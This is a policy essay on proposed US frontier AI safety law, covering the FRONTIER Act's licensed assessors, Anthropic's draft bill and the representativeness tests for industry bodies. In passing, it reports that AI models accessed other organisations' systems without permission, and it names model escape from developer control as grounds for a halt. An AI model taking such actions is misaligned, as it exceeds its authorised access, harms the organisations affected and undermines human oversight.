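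Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in December that the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed why Congress has to legislate. She was responding to a Senate hearing about advanced chips possibly reaching China, so her remark is weak evidence on whether AI companies write good safety tests. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) also quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits of every frontier developer. Purser said more powerful models are harder to oversee, partly because it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. This is a better reason for outside scrutiny, but it also means the reviewers need a great deal of technical skill.

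A public agency gets its authority from a statute and its mandate from elections, so its legitimacy does not depend on how many members it has. It is harder to say what would stop officials from using that authority to punish a company they dislike. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants any power to block models to include safeguards against political favouritism.

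### Whether an agency could keep up

Supporters of a self-regulatory organisation reply that the government pays too little, moves too slowly and knows too little about frontier models. An industry-funded body could pay the $1 million salaries that Thomas expects leading staff to need, borrow engineers from its members and use a fast route like FINRA's for minor rule changes.

OpenAI accepts much of this criticism. It asks Congress to let CAISI bring in outside researchers temporarily, and to let it hire quickly and pay competitively, as the government's semiconductor programme, CHIPS for America, could. Congress could therefore narrow the pay gap, though salaries of $1 million would be hard to defend to voters. OpenAI also points out that the government has expertise no company can match. It holds classified intelligence and employs specialists in biological, chemical and nuclear defence,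 who may know better than an AI company which details would help someone build a weapon.

The argument about pay is also weaker than it looks, because an agency would still need well-paid experts to supervise an industry body, though fewer than it would need to write the rules itself.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license assessors

Licensing is meant to draw on expertise from outside both the government and the AI companies. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is the most detailed proposal of this kind. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party (listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

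The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. The under secretary would also license "independent verification organizations", which would judge whether the largest developers' plans and practices were adequate but would not write rules for the industry.

A company comes under the bill if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties grow with its size.

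| Category | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety plan; have an annual audit of compliance |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed assessor to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

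A company must meet both financial thresholds to enter a category. A laboratory that had spent $30 billion but earned only $4 billion would therefore not need a licensed assessor, however dangerous its models were. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which seems a mistake because cheaper training methods may let smaller companies build equally dangerous models.

To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, how it would prescribe and check corrections, and how it would keep up with the technology. The under secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on these decisions.

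An assessor would have access to a developer's unredacted records, systems and staff. It would report at least every six months, and the government would receive each report at the same time as the developer, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to tell the assessor how it was responding, and the assessor would then have a week to judge whether the response was enough. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

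The rules on conflicts of interest are clearer for the annual audits than for the licensed assessors. For an audit, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. For licensed assessors, the bill leaves the details to the under secretary, who must require assessors to report their sources of funding and revenue and to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. But an assessor that owns no AI shares could still depend on the industry if three developers supplied most of its income.

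Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, would review this market every year. It would report how many assessors had licences, how independent they were, whether they could meet demand, and what kept others from entering. The review matters because the assessment duty, the strictest part of the law, would begin only a year after the under secretary first licensed an assessor able to do the work, so it would never begin if nobody qualified.

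An assessor could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, it lost its independence, or a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, it could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This incentive is well designed because an assessor that stayed quiet to please a client would risk its business.

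Under the bill, almost the only penalty an assessor would face is losing its licence. Nobody could sue a licensed assessor over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Fathom, which supports the bill, praises it for making competing verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes, but losing a licence is a mild penalty if many people have died. Without some protection from lawsuits, however, perhaps few organisations would take the work.

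### Competing private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had earlier proposed "regulatory markets". The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license several private regulators, and each company would have to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete by finding better or cheaper ways to reach the required outcomes. Unlike FINRA's members, the firms they regulate would be customers and could change regulator.

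These private regulators would set detailed requirements for their clients, so they would have more power than the FRONTIER Act's assessors, who mainly recommend corrections. The bill requires a developer to answer each recommendation in writing but does not itself require the developer to accept it. The under secretary's regulations are meant to cover when corrective action becomes mandatory.

Competition could also reward leniency. Anthropic (2026) called this danger "evaluator shopping" in the policy framework it published alongside Amodei's essay. It suggested that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases. A common industry fund could pay them, so that no evaluator depended on one client. The July version of the FRONTIER Act lets each developer choose among the licensed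 assessors, and random assignment would improve it at little cost.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Under licensing, officials ask whether an assessor is competent and independent. They can judge much of this from its accounts, its staff's qualifications and its past work. They no longer have to consider whom it represents or decide which groups deserve a voice, but somebody still has to decide how safe a model must be.

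Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property, by one of several listed routes such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

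The bill gives no method for estimating a model's benefits or risks. Suppose one assessor expects a model to bring $20 billion of benefits and sees a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. A second assessor who puts the chance at 3% gets an expected loss of $30 billion, and the same model fails. Nobody can measure such small probabilities precisely, so both assessors could be competent and honest. The calculation also doesn't account for who gains and who loses. Shareholders and customers might receive most of the $20 billion while people with no connection to the company carried most of the risk.

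The under secretary would approve each assessor's methods in advance and could narrow these differences by setting minimum requirements for assessments. If those requirements were vague, however, assessors would be making choices about public risk that supporters of public rule-making want an accountable official to make. Unlike a trade association, an assessor has no duty to members, but it is also unelected.

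Industry standards could also regain influence under this system. Each developer must explain in its safety plan how it incorporates widely accepted national, international and industry practices. If SAFA or the Frontier Model Forum published the best-known guidelines, assessors might come to expect every developer to follow them, even though no official had checked whom those bodies represented. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the under secretary to seek public comment on an industry guideline before assessors could treat it as the standard.

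### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has been showing members of Congress its own bill, based on its June framework. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the bill in early November as an early, private draft. The framework would cover more companies than the FRONTIER Act's top category. Its threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the House bill's, and a company must also have either $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending.

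The draft's power to stop a model is narrower. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the findings. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but could not act alone, and no other part of the government could suspend the model. The harm would have to meet the same size threshold as in the FRONTIER Act and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated research, the remaining danger on Amodei's list, would not by itself be grounds for a halt.

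Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model directly. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the company could ask for a hearing. A final order would require written findings and could be challenged in court. It would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on fresh evidence. No federal official could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way.

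Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. He seems right about emergencies, since a model that is already attacking computers may do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare a case. But a judge protects better against a vindictive administration. As a compromise, Anthropic suggested in its framework that an urgent restriction take effect at once and lapse if a court did not uphold it.

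Another option in the framework would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. It could act only on specific grounds, such as missing reports or a finding by the developer or the evaluator that a model posed a significant catastrophic risk. If the evaluator missed a danger and the paperwork was in order, the agency could not act. A private evaluator would then have more say over acceptable risk than the official responsible for protecting the public. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by letting the secretary make an independent finding.

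### Promises backed by existing law

The Cato Institute's review of the White House accord praised it for letting companies choose their auditors without a government licence. The review warns that regulators who write detailed requirements before any harm has happened could hold back useful products. If something goes wrong, the audit records can help a court tell a reckless company from one that followed the best available practice and was unlucky.

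On this view, no government has to authorise a rule-maker, because nobody can bind other companies. Each company decides beforehand what risk is acceptable, and a judge decides afterwards if the FTC or an injured person brings a case. This can work for harms that a company can pay for. It is much less convincing for an engineered pandemic, because compensation would come too late for the dead and the damages could exceed the company's assets.

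The Cato review also admits that the accord leaves the government's powers unclear. The accord does not settle who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects the company from legal action, or whether officials may still use export controls to shut down a model. A company could keep every promise and still not know what the government might do to it. People who favour light regulation because they fear arbitrary government should perhaps prefer a statute with clear limits.

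A Senate draft could strengthen companies' legal accountability without creating a rule-making body. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been revising an earlier AI bill, and versions reported in September would make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms. Courts could then enforce that duty as well as a company's own promises, though they would still have to decide what counts as adequate mitigation.

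### The bills after the November elections

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Those majorities can pass a bill in the House but are too small to override a presidential veto, which takes two thirds of each chamber. A frontier safety law will therefore need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes, and Trump has resisted anything that might hold back the AI industry. Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI committee to protect their own committees' authority.

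The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the House could vote in December on a package that included the bill. By late November the sponsors were rewriting it. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new risk disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office named the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as its targets. Trahan's new outline, published on 19 November, would let more protective state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), but she had not yet released the full text. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors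 will have to introduce it again.

The bill may lose some industry support because of the change on state laws. In September OpenAI endorsed the bill's requirement for independent assessments but not the bill as a whole (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*), and in its June blueprint it had asked Congress to override state laws on frontier safety. Anthropic's draft would also override some of them. A Democratic House is more likely to accept Trahan's version, since the party has just gained control of six more state governments and would be reluctant to weaken their laws.

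Gottheimer and Lawler's bill had only been announced by mid-September, and it too will have to start over in the new Congress if it hasn't passed by January. Amodei's agency and OpenAI's mandatory evaluations would also need legislation. The voluntary approach doesn't need a vote, so the accord will remain the main federal arrangement until Congress and the president agree on a replacement.

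## What happens to the tests when a few firms hold the field

EU farm law sets its thresholds for trades with many growers, where a single farm rarely decides whether an association qualifies. Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen companies by Thomas's estimate, so whether an association qualifies can depend on one company leaving or an official adding a few names to the list of developers.

### Thirty hypothetical developers

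Suppose a country has 30 AI developers with these invented shares of revenue: A has 35%, B 25%, C 15%, D 10% and E 5%, and the other 25 split the last 10% equally, at 0.4% each.

The five largest developers form an association and ask the government to make the association's testing rules binding on all 30 developers. If the government applies the thresholds that EU farm law sets for producers, the association passes the two-thirds market-share test with 90% of revenue. It fails the headcount test, because five of 30 is 17% and the law requires more than half. An association of the 25 small developers would get the opposite result, with 83% of the firms and 10% of the revenue.

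An official who wanted the five firms to succeed could narrow the reference group. If only eight of the 30 developers count as "frontier", and those eight include the five members, the association has 62.5% of the firms and passes both tests without recruiting anyone or changing its rules.

Narrowing the group is reasonable if the rules will bind only those eight companies. But if a government measures the association against eight firms and then binds all 30, the other 22 must obey a body that it never measured against them. A statute could prevent this by requiring the reference group to match the firms the rule would bind. The definition of "frontier" would still change as models improve, but officials could not use one definition for the test and a wider one for the rule.

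### How one company can end an authorisation

Now suppose the government drops the headcount test and A leaves the association. A still sells its models, so the members' share falls from 90% to 55%, below two thirds. If B leaves instead, the share falls to 65%, which also fails. The association could lose any one of C, D or E and still pass.

A's position is stronger than B's. If B leaves, the association can get back to 67% by recruiting five of the small developers. If A leaves, recruiting all 25 brings the association only to 65%, so no association without A can qualify. Any firm with more than a third of the market has an absolute veto over a two-thirds test. Smaller firms such as B have a weaker veto, which the association can overcome by recruiting enough other developers.

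A company with this power may never need to leave. If the others want two months of testing before each release and A wants one, A can threaten to resign when the authorisation comes up for renewal. The others must then accept one month or lose the power to bind anyone, including A. An authorisation test meant to protect outsiders from a group of competitors then lets the company with the most models in use set the terms on which it is regulated.

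How quickly the threat works depends on the statute. A fixed term, like the three years in the EU's fruit and vegetable rules, would keep A bound for a while after it left. If the government checked membership continuously, A would stop being bound within weeks. Fixed terms are therefore better, though three years would be a long time to rely on an old market share in AI.

The White House told the companies planning SAFA, the proposed standards authority, to find consensus first, which is effectively a stricter test than a two-thirds threshold. Taken literally, consensus means 100% agreement, which gives every company a veto.

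Large AI companies have stayed out of joint arrangements before. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that the White House was pressing Meta to join a voluntary review to which OpenAI, Google and others already submitted their models. By the end of September, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had drafted the White House accord and was promoting it as one "that the whole industry could come to" (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start'*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

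The accord was voluntary, and it went ahead despite those two absences. The absences might have stopped it if the accord had needed signatories with two thirds of the market before it could bind anyone.

Under some designs, one company's safety lapse could end a body's authorisation. Thomas discusses a proposal in which governments certify several private bodies and protect their members from lawsuits. If the government decertifies a body because of one member's lapse, every member loses that protection. This is meant to make companies join only strict bodies and watch each other. Thomas objects that the pressure is weak in a body with few members, and suggests a minimum membership. But in a field of a dozen companies, a minimum of seven leaves room for only one body, which eliminates competition between bodies.

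### Measuring concentration

Economists often summarise how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. In the hypothetical field, the calculation is

0.35² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 25 × 0.004² = 0.2204,

or about 0.22. Squaring gives large firms most of the weight. A contributes 0.1225, more than half of the total, while the 25 small developers together contribute 0.0004.

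Dividing one by the index gives the effective number of firms, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. Here it is about 4.5, so for a market-share test, the field is much more like one with four or five developers than one with thirty.

The index is a useful warning, but it can't show whether any company has a veto. Five firms with 20% each have an index of 0.20, close to the hypothetical field's 0.22, but an association of all five could lose any one member and keep 80% of the market. A field with one firm at 40% and sixty at 1% each has a lower index, about 0.17, but the large firm has an absolute veto over a two-thirds test because the others together hold only 60%. A government should also recalculate the association's share with each member removed in turn. This takes a few minutes once the shares are known, and it identifies the companies that could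 demand concessions by threatening to leave.

### The Forum, the accord and the planned standards authority

The Frontier Model Forum lists six members, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) names six signatories of the accord, but only four companies are on both lists. The table also shows which companies are planning SAFA and includes four well-known developers outside all these groups.

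| Companies | Forum member | Accord signatory | Planning SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia, SpaceX (xAI) | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral (France); Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot (China) | No | No | No |

Whether any of these groups would pass a majority headcount test depends on the reference group:

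| Reference group | Forum | Accord | SAFA planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | 4 of 5 (80%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| All eight companies in the Forum or the accord | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Those eight plus Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot | 6 of 12 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |

Three companies could claim to represent most of the field if officials counted only five American laboratories. If officials counted 12 developers, the Forum and the accord would each have six, which is not more than half. Leaving out any one of the four foreign companies, such as Mistral, would give both groups six of 11, or 55%, and they would pass. It seems unwise to let a company's legal obligations depend on which developers an official happens to count.

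If the reference group must match the firms that a rule would bind, a law covering every frontier model sold in the United States would need something like the longest list. The Forum and the accord would both fall short. Lawmakers could exclude foreign developers from the group for security reasons, but the law would then bind companies they had not counted.

Nvidia is hard to classify because it releases AI models, but its main business is selling the chips on which other companies train theirs. The accord is addressed to companies that train and deploy frontier models (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). If officials counted Nvidia as a chip supplier, they should arguably count its competitor AMD too. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, attended the White House meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed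 his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Adding AMD to the twelve would bring both groups down to 46%.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group for the security of AI systems, has the opposite profile. It began in July 2026 with about two dozen members and had more than 120 a week later. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had not joined. Nvidia helped lead the drafting of the alliance's first proposal, and Amazon and Microsoft have contributed software.

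The Alliance has 120 members, but they include companies such as BlackRock, Capital One and Visa, which mainly use AI or invest in it. Counting every organisation with an interest in AI security would give Visa the same weight as OpenAI, while counting only frontier developers would exclude most of the members.

The Alliance and SAFA both want to write rules on incident reporting. The Alliance proposed a confidential channel through which organisations would report security incidents, misbehaviour by AI agents and near misses. SAFA would represent the companies whose models cause many of the best-known incidents, and the Alliance would represent many of the organisations that have to deal with them. A government that wanted one binding rule could ask the two to agree on a text and assess their membership together, as the European court assessed the signatories of the parental leave agreement.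 That would be better than choosing the group whose membership happened to suit the test.

### Revenue, computing power or users

Farm law measures share by volume, which works tolerably well for apples, but AI has no comparable unit. Officials could measure a developer's share by its revenue, the computing power it controls or the number of people who use its models, and the choice can decide who passes the test.

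Suppose firms A to E have the revenue shares given earlier but different shares on the other two measures. B sells mostly to businesses, C also runs a search engine and D owns a social network. These figures are invented too.

| Developer | Revenue | Computing power | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| B | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| C | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| D | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| E | 5% | 5% | 3% |
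| The other 25 | 10% | 10% | 12% |

An association of A, B and C would have 75% of revenue, 70% of computing power and 60% of users, so it would pass a two-thirds test on revenue and computing power but fail on users. If D replaced B, the association would have 60% of revenue, 70% of computing power and 80% of users, so it would fail only on revenue. The measure also affects who has a veto. A has an absolute veto if officials count revenue, but no firm has one if they count computing power or users, because no firm holds more than a third of either.

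A September headline on NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) put OpenAI's revenue run rate, its recent revenue projected over a full year, near $70 billion. That would give OpenAI an absolute veto over a two-thirds revenue test if the whole field earned less than $210 billion a year. Whether the field's total falls below that level depends partly on how officials define AI revenue, and a broad definition could remove OpenAI's veto even if no customer changed supplier. Officials would have to decide whether Google's AI revenue includes advertising shown beside AI-written search answers, and whether money that Microsoft earns by selling access to OpenAI's models belongs to Microsoft, OpenAI or both.

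Computing power comes closer to measuring what a company could build. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported in July that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model. Huawei could supply 16,000, or 8%. OpenAI planned to run an automated AI researcher on about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek had in total. If those were the only two companies in the field, and officials counted only the computing power OpenAI planned to use for that researcher, DeepSeek would be one of two companies but have about 11% of the computing power.

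A developer with a small share of computing power can still be important. In the same month the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which lagged the best American models but was good enough to alarm officials in Washington. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said Moonshot had almost certainly trained it on advanced Nvidia chips that were either smuggled into China or located in Thailand and used remotely. A company that obtained chips this way would be unlikely to declare them to a body checking market shares, so a computing test could miss some of the developers a safety regulator would most want to find.

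Officials would also need to decide whether to count computing power for the company that owns the machines or the one that uses them to train or run a model. Amazon and Microsoft rent out many of their machines, including to AI developers. Counting by owner raises the Forum's share, because both companies are members, and lowers the accord's share, because neither signed. If officials count by user, the two companies' absence lowers the accord's share much less. Counting by user fits a testing rule better, since the developer decides what to train and when to release it.

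A user count based on accounts would understate how many people use models from developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which publish their models' weights. People can run copies on their own machines, and the developer may never know how many there are. The count would also overstate use at companies that add an AI feature to an app people already open every day, unless officials could separate those who use the feature from those who scroll past it.

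### Requiring both tests

The obvious remedy is to require both a share of revenue and a share of firms, as farm law does for producers. In the original hypothetical field, the five large developers would then need 11 small ones to reach 16 of the 30 firms. The small developers would add only 4.4 percentage points to the association's revenue share, so the large ones would need them almost entirely for the firm count. The small developers could then bargain for cheaper safety tests or more time to comply, which is roughly the purpose of the double threshold.

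It would also give small firms a veto of their own. If 15 of them stayed out, the association could never include more than half the field, although those 15 would have only 6% of the revenue. Such a veto may be acceptable for a rule on paperwork, but it is harder to accept for a test that might stop the release of a model able to help someone build a weapon.

Large developers could also recruit small ones that depend on them. A start-up that rents its computing power from C, or has A as its main investor, may find it hard to refuse an invitation. A statute should leave such firms out of the headcount, or count each group of connected companies once. Otherwise the second threshold might mostly measure the large firms' influence over these firms.

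A double threshold does nothing about A's veto, since A can still leave and take 35% of the revenue with it.

### Capping a single firm's weight

A cap can apply to votes inside the association. If members' votes were proportional to their revenue, A and B would hold two thirds of the votes in the five-member association and could pass any rule by themselves. With a cap of 25% on each member's share of the votes, A, B and C would have 25% each, D about 17% and E about 8%, so no two firms could form a majority. A cap of 20% would give all five equal votes, and a lower cap would be impossible with five members.

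But a cap on votes makes membership less attractive to the company whose departure would do the most damage. A may see little reason to stay in a body where much smaller firms can outvote it, especially if its exit would end the body's authority. Caps on votes therefore work best when the law requires membership. A company that can't leave may still lobby politicians against the body, as Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk reportedly did before the draft executive order stalled, but it can't end the authorisation by resigning.

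Where membership stays voluntary, it may be better to put the cap in the representativeness test itself. Suppose the government counts no developer for more than 20 percentage points of the market. A and B then count for 20 each, and the whole field adds up to 80 points. The five-member association has 70 of the 80, or 87.5%. If A leaves, the association falls to 62.5% and fails the test, but nine small developers could bring it back to 67%. A would still be influential, but it would no longer have an absolute veto. The cap would make the government's measure of the market somewhat less accurate, but that seems acceptable if it makes it harder for a firm to use the authorisation as leverage.

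### Seats for small and open-weight developers

Reserved seats would help developers whose interests a large association might overlook. Two such seats on a board with five large developers would guarantee a hearing but little else, since the five could always outvote the two. A statute could also require the support of at least one reserved member for rules that mainly burden small or open-weight developers. That veto would be narrower than the one the double threshold creates, and it would not apply to rules aimed at the largest models.

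Legislators would need to define who can hold the seats. Some of the companies most active in open AI software are very large, as the Open Secure AI Alliance shows. If a seat for open-weight developers had no size limit, Nvidia could take it, and a small company that publishes its only model might be no better represented than before. Separate seats for small developers and open-weight developers would avoid this if the companies in each category chose their own representative.

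### Asking about independence instead of share

A government could also drop the market-share test and ask instead whether the people who approve the rules are independent of the companies. This is attractive in a field with about four or five effective firms, because an independent majority doesn't depend on which of them has joined. Thomas also argues that a small membership concentrates power, and wants strong whistleblower protection and a supervising agency willing to intervene, as well as independent board members.

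Early reports on SAFA suggest how such a test might work in practice. Its planners considered Arati Prabhakar and Sriram Krishnan, both former White House technology officials, for chief executive, according to Asianet Newsable. Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and David Friedberg, a venture capitalist, were on a shortlist for chair. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the AI evaluation non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

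Several of these people might well be good at the job. But under a test that barred material ties to a regulated firm, Friedberg's investments would need close scrutiny, and Christiano's position at the foundation would probably rule him out as an independent governor. He could still be an adviser, perhaps the role in which a body most needs people who know the laboratories from inside. The more basic problem is that three companies drew up the list. The independence test would do little to reassure the other developers unless a public authority or a wider selection committee made the appointments.

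Nguyen and colleagues point out that expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies, so the pool of independent candidates is small. Companies also usually give outsiders access to models one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. Unless the law gave the board a right of access, A could deny even an entirely independent board direct evidence about 35% of the hypothetical market, which would restore the single-company veto in another form.

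For frontier AI, independence and a capped count both seem more useful than an ordinary market-share test. When two or three companies hold most of the market, a high share mainly shows that those companies agree, which a government could learn by asking them.

### What data would show which measure is best

The right measure depends on what the government wants to learn from it. If it wants to check that an ordinary developer can afford a rule, headcount is the natural choice, and officials need to know how much the rule costs companies of different sizes. A $2 million test may be trivial for company A and ruinous for a company with 0.4% of the revenue.

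If the purpose is to prevent undercutting, officials need to know how easily customers would move to a developer outside the rule. Revenue is a fair guide if customers would move mainly to other large companies, but a poor one if a business can switch in an afternoon to a free model from a developer that earns almost nothing. Records of what customers did after past delays, price rises and suspensions would help show which is more likely.

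If the purpose is to cover dangerous models, none of the three measures is obviously right. Officials could give every developer's best model the same tests of cyber and biological abilities and see which measure best predicts the results. If dangerous models regularly came from companies with little revenue but a lot of computing power, there would be a strong case for counting developers by computing power. If they also came from companies with little of either, the government would do better to count developers by what their models can do.

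Incident reports would provide a second check, but the current ones come mostly from companies that chose to disclose them. Mascellino lists four cases in which Anthropic's models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, along with testing incidents that Meta and OpenAI disclosed. A small developer may have had several accidents and disclosed none, so these cases don't show that only large developers have them. The Alliance's proposed reporting channel would collect reports of near misses from many more organisations, though in August the three laboratories planning SAFA had still not joined. A legal duty to report, like the 72-hour rule in the FRONTIER Act, would produce more comparable figures if it also covered developers too small to affect a revenue test.

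## What happens to the tests when the field is new

A membership count measures an association's share of an industry on one day. Suppose an association has six of a country's eight frontier developers when the government authorises it. A year later, six more companies have crossed the legal threshold and only one of them has joined. The association now has seven of 14, or half, and would fail the majority headcount test it passed the year before, although no member has left.

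Companies that don't exist yet are even harder to represent. They can't join the industry body or comment on a draft, but a safety rule may determine whether they can afford to start. When others negotiated without UEAPME, it could at least complain in court.

A new field also offers few reliable signs of competence. An association's past work is some evidence, but it favours whichever group started first, and starting first may show only that the founders knew each other. Checking whether a body's judgements are right takes years even where the results are easy to see, as with bond defaults. The Senate Banking Committee's *Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006* (2006) reported that well under 1% of bonds rated AAA default within ten years, against about 45% of those rated B. Those figures suggest that ratings separate safe bonds from risky ones, but they took a decade of results to produce.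 A comparable record for a body that tests models for help with biological weapons would have to include real attacks.

Before it can count anything, a government needs someone to decide which companies are in the field.

### Who draws the line around the frontier

Hassabis would have the standards body choose a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "Frontier-class", and any organisation that built such a model would become a frontier lab. Google would start with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, although it considers that measure both too broad and too narrow. It would have either NIST or the industry body quickly replace the threshold with a test of models' ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google seems not to mind which of them writes the test, although NIST is a government agency and the industry body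 would be run partly by the companies concerned.

Thomas gives the supervising agency the job of setting the membership boundary and expects established companies to push for one that suits them, because membership determines who pays for compliance and who votes on the rules.

A body that sets its own threshold for voting can choose who votes. Suppose seven developers score 92, 90, 88, 81, 79, 74 and 73 on a benchmark. The top three want a rule that requires very expensive tests, and the other four oppose it.

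| Score needed to join | Members | Members in favour of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| 75 | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 80 | 4 | 3 (75%) |

If the top three companies founded the body and set the first threshold, they could turn their minority into a majority by choosing 75 instead of 70, and they might have a respectable technical reason for doing so. Changing the benchmark could have the same effect less visibly, since a company that is strong in biology might score badly on a test of hacking.

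Under Hassabis's plan, the two excluded companies would be exempt from the rule, so the three founders would risk being undercut. The founders could avoid this by passing the rule first and lowering the threshold later. The two newcomers would then have to follow a rule they could have helped to defeat. Together with the other two opponents, they would have the votes to repeal it, but only if a simple majority were enough and the supervising agency agreed.

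Exclusion could also hurt a company commercially. Hassabis expects the status of frontier lab to carry "significant prestige", and a bank choosing between two models may well prefer the one from a recognised lab.

Whoever controls the threshold also has to decide whether it should rise as models improve. A fixed threshold brings in more companies every year, because training gets cheaper and methods spread. A threshold that rises with the best models keeps the membership small, but it can drop a company whose model is as dangerous as it was the year before. A fixed threshold seems better for a safety rule, because a model that can help someone make a virus is still dangerous after a rival releases a stronger one.

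Taking the decision away from the body has a drawback, because its staff would test new models constantly and would probably be the first to notice that a benchmark had become too easy. Hassabis suggests updating the evaluations every quarter at first, which is much faster than most agencies change a rule. An agency without its own testers would have to rely on the body's advice, so the body would effectively control the threshold.

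However, the knowledge lies mainly with the technical staff, who have less of a conflict of interest than the members, so a statute could let the staff publish their recommendations and send them straight to the agency without a board vote. It could also make a new member's vote effective immediately but delay any loss of votes until the next board election. Companies would then gain less by moving the line just before an important decision.

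### American credit ratings and the value of being known

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. They don't write rules for an industry, but US regulators gave their ratings legal effect and so had to decide which agencies' ratings counted. According to an article from the Cato Institute, the SEC faced this question in 1975, when it wanted to link the capital that brokers must hold to the quality of their bonds. Brokers had to subtract part of each bond's value when calculating their capital, but could subtract less if a "nationally recognized" agency had rated the bond investment grade.

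The SEC wanted ratings that the market already trusted, which was a reasonable shortcut for one technical rule. But Congress and other regulators then adopted its term, "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". By 2006 the term helped determine what money market funds, banks, insurers and state pension funds could buy, and the SEC had still not defined it.

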